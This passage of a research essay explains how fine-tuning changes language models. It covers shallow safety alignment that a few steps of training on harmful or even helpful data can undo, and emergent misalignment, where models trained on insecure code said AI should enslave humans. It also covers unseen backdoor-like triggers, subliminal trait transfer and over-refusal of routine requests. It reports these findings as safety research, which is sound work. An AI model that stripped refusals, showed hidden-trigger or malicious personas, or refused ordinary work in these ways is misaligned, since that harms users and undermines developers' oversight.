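Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The training prompt has the features (1, 1), and the trainer wants to raise the output on it by 1. The smallest change that does this adds 0.5 to each weight. Gradient descent makes the same change, because every step moves the weights in the direction (1, 1).

For another prompt, with the features (1, −0.5), the output rises by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, although nobody trained the model on that prompt. The output falls by 0.75 for a prompt with the features (0.5, −2) and does not change for one with (1, −1).

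Other changes to the weights would fit the training example equally well. Adding 1 to either weight alone also raises the training output by 1, but the two changes have different effects on the output for (1, −0.5). Changing the first weight raises that output by 1 instead of 0.25, and changing the second lowers it by 0.5. The training method determines which change is made. In a network with billions of weights, far more changes fit the training data equally well, which may be one reason why LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach equal scores with different weights.

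Anyone with the model and the training data can do this calculation for a given prompt, but not for prompts nobody has thought of. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, and a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them.

The two-weight model is also unusually easy to predict. Its output is a straight-line function of its weights, so the formula stays exact however long training lasts. Now make the model a single neuron, which outputs zero whenever the sum is negative:

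$$f(x) = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

If the weights start at (0.1, 0.3), the sum for the prompt (1, −0.5) is −0.05, so the output is 0. A tiny change to the weights leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no effect. But after training has added 0.5 to each weight, the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the output is also 0.2. The neuron turned on a fifth of the way through training, which no one could have predicted from the initial gradient alone.

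Ren accepts that the terms missing from the formula can matter in the long run, and relies on the formula only for single steps and short stretches. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, a list of the prompts most affected at the start could remain useful for longer than a forecast of how much each will change.

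### Side effects within a single answer

Ren and Sutherland use the same analysis to explain some odd behaviour in fine-tuned language models. They suggest that training on the answer to one question can also make that answer's phrases and facts more likely to appear in answers to other questions. The model would then hallucinate by giving a fluent answer that uses phrases or facts from the answer to a different question.

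They also describe a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models on people's preferences. DPO is meant to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. If training runs too long, even the preferred replies can become less probable.

To see how this can happen, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's score rises most. After one large step, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The second token has lost almost a third of its probability, although training did not target it. If the preferred reply starts with that token, training has to raise its score enough to offset the loss.

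### Old mechanisms, reused and extended

The formula treats the network as one long list of weights and doesn't describe its mechanisms. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied which mechanisms fine-tuning changes, using small transformers whose abilities they had chosen.

One of Jain and colleagues' models had learned to count the letter "a" in a string but had rarely practised counting "b". They fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get every answer right by counting "a" and adding one, and the evidence suggests that it did something like this. It did well only on strings that followed the pattern. A simple probe could still read the number of "a"s from its intermediate activations, and when the fine-tuning had used a small learning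 rate, disabling just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill. They call this kind of small change on top of an existing skill a wrapper.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that had learned to write children's stories with features such as plot twists. When they fine-tuned these models to leave the twists out, the most effective method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to bring twists back, the share was 44% or 56% for the model that had originally learned twists, depending on the learning rate, and 31% for the comparison model. Testing behaviour alone before this retraining would not have shown which model still had the ability.

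Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in Llama-7B, a full-sized language model. They told the model which objects were in seven boxes and then asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, even though arithmetic doesn't involve keeping track of objects in boxes. This side effect was beneficial, but a harmful one would have been just as hard to foresee.

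Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads that could match Llama-7B's full accuracy with the other heads disabled. In the models fine-tuned from it on arithmetic, the same 72 heads scored 72–73%, which is 88–89% of the full models' accuracy. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

That explains most of the performance but less of the improvement. The 72 heads gained 6 or 7 points, while the whole model gained 16. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly the original set. So fine-tuning had also added heads to the circuit.

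*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) further qualifies the idea of reuse. Some trainers first locate the neurons that matter most for a task and then update only those. Chen, Zhu and Wang argue that when the task is new to the model, the neurons that seem important before training differ drastically from those that govern the task afterwards, so the trainer may freeze weights the model needs. They instead do a brief trial run on 1% of the data and extrapolate along the direction the weights moved. Because different random choices in fine-tuning lead to different final weights, they extrapolate over a range of distances and average the results.

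These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning, so training had a mechanism to strengthen. If a model has no such mechanism, training has to create one, and inspecting the original weights cannot show where it will be.

Fine-tuning may also disturb features unrelated to the task. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight Google model, on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The activations before and after training pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at every layer tested. But the features that a sparse autoencoder found in those activations changed much more, with similarity as low as 0.557 for the inference task and 0.707 for the refusals.

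Both measurements can be right. An activation might have two parts at right angles, one of length 10 that is common to all text and one of length 2 that carries the meaning. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with another of length 2 at right angles to both, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 100/104, or about 0.96. The average similarity between whole activations can therefore stay high even when the part that carries the meaning has changed completely.

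Chopra found that every task disrupted some unrelated features, and that safety training affected early layers more than the other tasks did. It is unclear how much weight these findings deserve, because the model is small and the autoencoder had learned its features from the original model's activations. Ladner and Althoff showed that swapping in a single synonym can displace many of an autoencoder's top features, so part of the measured disruption may come from the autoencoder. Still, high similarity between raw activations clearly does not prove that fine-tuning left the rest of the model unchanged.

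### Refusal in the first few words

A developer's safety training is another round of fine-tuning, and it too may leave the old abilities in place beneath a shallow change in behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this change was largely confined to the first few words of the reply in the models they studied.

When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base model, which had no safety training, and started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training could therefore get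 most of its effect by making the apology likely.

To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token, on harmful replies written in advance. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the safety-trained model gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the base model's. The result is zero where the two models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a reply had begun to comply, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. With enough of the harmful reply already in place, the models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, compared with almost never when they started from scratch.

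Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to do something dangerous and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training has almost no harmful openings to penalise.

The same shallowness helps explain why fine-tuning undoes refusals so quickly. A safety-trained model gives a compliant opening very little probability, so the gap in the update formula is large at the first tokens of a harmful example. The gap is smaller at later tokens because the model already predicts them fairly well. The first tokens, where the safety training is concentrated, therefore contribute most to the update. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six training steps on harmful examples raised the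 share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The formula is also easiest to apply to the first token, since every later token depends on the ones before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it only to the first token to study over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to decline harmless requests. The overlap between prompts that lets a few harmful examples weaken many refusals can also spread refusals to harmless requests.

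### One signal behind many refusals

Refusal is also concentrated inside the network. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in each of 13 open chat models to a single direction in the model's activations. Each model seems to use the same internal signal to refuse requests about quite different dangers.

A small example shows why that makes refusals fragile. Two harmful prompts might have the features (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), where the first two numbers represent their topics and the third represents the shared refusal signal. The smallest weight change that lowers the first prompt's refusal score by 1 also lowers the second's by 0.9. Without the shared signal, the second score would not change. Real networks are far more complicated, but this fits what Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). After training on a small number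 of harmful examples, their models complied with harmful requests of almost any kind, including ones unlike the training examples.

A model can produce a harmful reply even when its internal state contains signs that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these signs become easier to detect as the reply gets longer. They show up clearly at special tokens inserted partway through the reply, by default those that mark the start of the assistant's turn, but not in the words of the reply. A developer could build a safety check that uses these signs, but anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run it.

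### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that safety training is fragile because its dataset is so small. Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. A model trained on several datasets is therefore like a single file of limited size that has to hold them all.

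Ji and colleagues derive what happens when a small amount of new data disturbs this arrangement. Up to a constant factor,

$$|D_{\mathrm{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\mathrm{pre}} \approx |D_{\mathrm{safe}}|\;\Delta_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how far the model moves away from it. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring stretches further. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the safety data, further training should move the model about 100,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data.

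The derivation of that ratio assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the datasets as if the model learned them together, whereas developers use them one after another.

The experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during ordinary fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the replies of earlier ones and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's replies gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The largest difference was about 0.1, but the smallest was 0.0002, too small to mean much on its own.

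In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe examples started out safest, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The first-order formula suggests a simpler reason for the fast early decline. A model with more safety training gives unsafe replies a lower probability, so the gap is larger and the first steps move it further. It's less clear why these models end up less safe than the others.

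The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If that trend continues, the fall would be faster still in today's leading models. But those models are well beyond the ranges Ji and colleagues tested, which were 0.5 to 7 billion weights and 2 to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

### Harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested what happens to refusals when two models are trained on popular datasets meant to make models more useful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful responses, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. After one pass through the data, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst possible grade.

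| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety got worse in all five cases, though the models still avoided the worst grade on most requests. Deliberately harmful examples did much more damage. (Narrow sets of bad examples can also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment.)

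The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so carelessness does not explain the result. More aggressive settings generally did more damage, but further passes through the data did not always do so. The damage also varied by subject. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable, so a quick check on another subject could have missed much of the damage.

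Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else, or being helpful may conflict with refusing. The later work on shallow refusals makes the second explanation more concrete. In a dataset of helpful responses, nearly every reply begins by doing what the user asked. Training on it makes such openings more likely in general, and when a refusal depends on its opening words, little else keeps the model from complying.

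Adding safety examples to the training data helped only up to a point. With 250 mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the original 5.5%. OpenAI could require such a mixture for GPT-3.5 Turbo because customers fine-tune it on OpenAI's servers, but Meta cannot require it of someone who trains a copy of Llama 2 at home. That person may not know to check the model's refusals.

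### Whether newer safety training holds better

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are old models, so their percentages are not reliable estimates for models released in 2025 or 2026. Newer training methods can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues' 2024 study included one that trains the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the model more robust to several attacks that work by getting past the opening words of a reply.

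*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training in stages with standard DPO on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed every token of 200 unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the beginning of the reply.

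These measurements of depth were taken before anyone fine-tuned the models for another purpose, so they don't show whether the refusals would last. Deeper refusals should hold up better against training that mainly changes the opening words. They may do no better against the pull that Ji and colleagues describe, because the safety data would still be tiny compared with the pretraining data. And if refusals on many subjects still share one internal signal, training that weakens the signal would weaken them all, however far into the reply they extend. Before release, a developer can test whether refusals last by fine-tuning copies of the model on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca and repeating the harmful requests, but the results would apply only to the datasets tested.

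## How narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

The loss of refusals makes some sense in hindsight, because training on helpful answers makes their opening words more likely and the opening words of refusals less likely. Other side effects of fine-tuning are much harder to anticipate from the data. Models trained on flawed computer code have given users answers stating that AI should enslave humanity, and models trained on lists of numbers have become more likely to name a particular animal as their favourite.

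### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for help with Python programming. Every answer contained code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. According to a summary on the publisher's site Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

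Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They found it in several models, including the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to Nature Asia, it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't be the cause. The cause seems to be the combination of an innocent request and a harmful answer.

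Emergent misalignment is also different from the loss of refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in an open-weight Qwen model but saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The model misbehaved in response to harmless questions, so a developer who checks a derivative only for refusals could miss the problem.

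### Other data with the same effect

Insecure code was a fairly weak trigger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

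Fine-tuning on correct answers caused no misalignment. The misalignment rate was 17.7% after training on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch when screening training data by eye.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, so the model never saw bad advice written by someone else. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the retrained models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona".

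A language model wrote the bad advice, and the evidence is mixed on whether human-written data also causes broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this using chemistry questions and human answers from the Stack Exchange sites. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers also caused it, but to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

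Training data can cause emergent misalignment even when nothing in it is wrong. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some emergent misalignment. They found none when they trained it on popular tastes as a control. Screening a dataset for harmful content would not remove answers about recorder music.

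### Old bird names and an unseen trigger

Narrow training data can also change the persona a model appears to have or the period it appears to live in. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then behaved in other conversations as though it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said there were 38 US states (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

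In another experiment, they trained a model on the goals of the good robot in the second *Terminator* film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. No training example contained this behaviour. The model presumably drew on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

In an ordinary backdoor, somebody plants the trigger in the training data, so a careful search might find it. Here the trigger was not in the data at all, which means that someone assembling such a dataset could create a trigger by accident.

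### Subliminal learning

A reader can see what is odd about training data that contains wrong advice or old bird names. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears to contain no trace of it, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it on open-weight models.

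1. A teacher model receives a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model, without the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

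The student often says that it likes cats. Cloud and colleagues found that a student generally picks up its teacher's trait only when both are built on the same starting model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this requirement when the teacher acquired its trait through training.

Say that both start from the weights $\Phi_0$, and that the teacher took one small training step towards the trait, ending at $\Phi_0 + \varepsilon\delta$. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output on some number prompt changes with each weight. The teacher's output on that prompt then differs from the original model's by about $\varepsilon J\delta$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

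$$\Delta\Phi_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\delta$$

Comparing this with the teacher's own step gives

$$\delta\cdot\Delta\Phi_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher's step followed the gradient towards a preference for cats, then to a first approximation the student's step strengthens its preference for cats or leaves it unchanged.

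For example, suppose the weights in the two-weight model from the previous section start at (0, 0), and the teacher trains on the prompt (1, 1) until its weights are (0.5, 0.5) and its output there is 1. On the unrelated prompt (1, −0.5), the teacher's output is now 0.25. A student that also starts at (0, 0) can match that output by changing its weights to (0.2, −0.1). Its output on (1, 1) then rises from 0 to 0.1, although it was never trained on that prompt. If the student also matched the teacher on a second unrelated prompt, such as (0.5, −2), its weights would equal the teacher's.

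If the student starts at (1, 0) instead, its output on (1, −0.5) is 1 and must fall by 0.75 to match the teacher's. The smallest change that does this is (−0.6, 0.3). That change also lowers the student's output on (1, 1) from 1, which matched the teacher's, to 0.7, so imitating the teacher on one prompt has made the student less like the teacher on the other.

The theorem covers only one small training step and sets no minimum on how much of the trait the student acquires. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, since a prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

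In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues measured how often the student mentioned one animal, the wolf, after training with LoRA at various ranks. The baseline was 8.9%.

| Training prompt | Test prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | Same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen..." | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
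| "You are ChatGPT..." | Same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | "You are Qwen..." | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred strongly only when training and testing used the same system prompt, and even then the effect was much weaker at LoRA rank 256 than at rank 32. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect for any animal. They also recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

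That offers limited reassurance about open-weight models, because many people fine-tune them with LoRA, and chat software often inserts the same default system prompt in training and in use. Nief and colleagues' study also can't settle what happens in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The shared starting model matters most for families of derivatives. Thousands of people may build on one open base, and it's common to train one model on another's text. If both models come from the same base, they meet the theorem's main condition. A small company could filter the answers of somebody else's derivative for anything objectionable, train its own model on the rest, and still import part of a trait that neither party knew about. It could reduce the risk by using text from a model with a different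 base, but it would have to know which base that model came from.

### Features for a harmful character

Subliminal learning can be explained in terms of a model's weights, but researchers have looked for an explanation of emergent misalignment in the activations. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model. They ran it on the chat model before and after bad-advice training and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. Then they added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model misbehaved, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether they stopped misbehaving.

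The strongest of these, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its increase in activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several other strong features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

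When the researchers changed the feature, the behaviour changed with it, which is better evidence than a label on the feature would be. But they selected features for their ability to cause misalignment, so it isn't surprising that these features cause it. A single evil character also doesn't fully explain the results. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved in a noticeably different pattern from those trained on bad advice, and no model's pattern matched that of any one feature.

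OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen. The one that fell most is normally active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and seems to represent ChatGPT's usual explanatory manner. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. Removing features like this one from the original model often caused little misbehaviour. So training on bad advice appears both to strengthen features that drive misbehaviour and to weaken others that suppress it.

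Open-weight models show something similar. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop similar internal directions for misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moves activations in similar directions for training questions and unrelated test questions.

### Why a broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could, in principle, learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour. The existence of a direction inside the network that produces broadly harmful behaviour doesn't explain why training uses that direction when a narrower change would also fit the data.

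Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Efficiency here could mean getting the same result with a smaller change to the weights. Suppose a model has one weight for medical topics and one for giving advice of any kind. A medical question has the features (1, 3), and a financial one has (0, 3). The smallest weight change that raises the bad-advice score on medical questions by 1 is (0.1, 0.3), with a length of about 0.32. It also raises the score on financial questions by 0.9. The change that affects only medical questions is (1, 0), which is more than three times as long. Gradient descent from the starting weights finds the shorter change.

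Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the learning rate during training. They hoped to find one that taught the model the advice equally well but left it better behaved elsewhere. None did so to any meaningful extent. A narrow solution may still exist, but ordinary adjustments to training don't find it.

Adding different data might limit the change in unrelated behaviour. If the trainer adds financial questions with good answers to the small example, only (1, 0) fits all the data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a consistent result. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models on three kinds of harmful advice, but made half of each dataset ordinary conversation. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Mixing helps less when there is more bad data to offset or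 when the bad data is potent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, health data needed to be only 25% wrong to cause mild misalignment, while code needed to be 75% insecure.

It also matters which layers are trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on unsafe advice, updating either three early layers or three late ones. Among models that had learned the unsafe behaviour equally well, those trained on late layers generally showed less of it on other subjects. LoRA rank and weight decay, which trainers often use to restrain a model, made little difference. The choice of layers didn't help with sycophancy, which spread to new subjects almost completely either way.

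### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, at Anthropic, offer a more general account, which they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text by many kinds of author and character, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a training example acts as evidence about the Assistant, making the network more likely to portray the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

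In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues think is too strong, fine-tuning resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{example}) \propto P(\text{example} \mid \text{character})\;P(\text{character})$$

We can apply this to the insecure-code experiment with invented numbers. Suppose the Assistant starts out 99% likely to be honest and 1% likely to be malicious. An honest character puts a hidden security hole in 1% of its answers, and a malicious character does so in 50%. After one insecure answer to an innocent request, the probability of malice rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. But if a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters supply it equally often, so the probability of malice stays at 1%.

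That is what happened in the teaching control. The bird-name result also fits the theory, since someone who uses 19th-century names is more likely to hold other 19th-century beliefs. The toxic persona feature was already present in the base model, as one would expect from the theory.

The theory is less useful for making predictions. A taste for recorder music could equally suggest a perverse character or a harmless eccentric, and it's easy to choose between them once the result is known. Subliminal learning is even harder to explain this way. A reader can't tell from a filtered list of numbers that its author likes wolves, and it's unclear why the rank of a LoRA update should affect which character the numbers suggest.

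In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) challenge more directly the idea that training merely selects a character. They trained three open-weight models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. If the idea were right, supervised examples of a trait and rewards for the same trait should have similar side effects, but the side effects were noticeably different. Some also went against what human psychology would suggest. Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to help with harmful requests.

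The model may instead be forgetting its earlier training and sliding back towards its base model, though this can't be the whole explanation. There is some evidence for forgetting. Hunter and colleagues saw Qwen3.5-9B drift towards its base version whatever trait they trained. Zhang and colleagues found a question-by-question correlation of about 0.3 between the harmlessness scores of misaligned models and those of their base models. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

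Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine and everything purposeful in its behaviour belongs to the Assistant, while at the other, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In one test they describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant a task the model likes and tails one it dislikes. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text that was supposed to be the user's, which would be surprising if the network were a neutral engine, but Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle much.

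The persona selection model is probably most useful for choosing what to test. Before training on a dataset, someone can ask what kind of person would have written its answers, then check the fine-tuned model for that person's other habits. This method will miss side effects that don't fit such a person.

### How far the experiments apply to ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model don't use 6,000 examples of one kind of bad answer. Hunter and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2026), who warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be valid stand-ins for models with more general training. The low rates after training on mixed data are consistent with this warning.

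The reported rates also depend heavily on the questions. The 20% rate for insecure code comes from questions selected to bring the behaviour out. Zhang and colleagues tried larger sets, including 1,414 ordinary user questions, and found that the original questions almost always got the worst answers. The results also depend on the base model. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the effect of training on unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medical questions much less in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct than in the other four models.

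Training can also leave a model incoherent, and its alarming answers may then be poor evidence of misalignment. Researchers usually grade coherence separately and discard or resample incoherent answers, so the measured rate of misalignment depends on the coherence threshold they choose. Wang and colleagues' smallest models scored as highly misaligned even after training on correct answers, which the researchers attributed to the models' lack of ability.

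Rao and colleagues trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. After one round of bad advice, about 40 good examples were enough to realign the model. Wang and colleagues had also realigned GPT-4o in 35 training steps. A second round of bad advice then had little effect on the Qwen model, but the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. They also found that a sharp turn in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently accompany the behaviour.

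Emergent misalignment is real, but we can't tell much from its size in any one experiment about how often it happens in practice. Models with ordinary training data provide better evidence. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended habits in released models. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, but each chunk also has incidental features. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code.

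When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search. A language model writes prompts that combine randomly chosen attributes, such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes or no", and a judge scores the replies for a given fault. The search then repeats, using the attributes of the worst cases more often. Of the 75 prompts that it kept for each fault, 52% made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5 and 85% for the open-weight Tülu 3. The search had selected these prompts for failure, so the percentages aren't rates in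 normal use. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the models typically still failed tens of per cent of the time, so the faults didn't depend only on the exact wording.

Tülu 3 is a derivative of Llama 3.1 whose makers published all the data they trained it on. Murray and colleagues used that data to trace many of the model's faults to particular patterns in it, often a simple correlation that nobody had noticed. Most derivatives are released without their training data, so people who find a strange behaviour in one usually can't trace it this way.

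These habits are much milder than calling for humanity to be enslaved, but they arose even though careful developers used data meant to be good. They are probably a better guide than the insecure-code experiment to what will go wrong when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on company documents.

### Inoculation prompting

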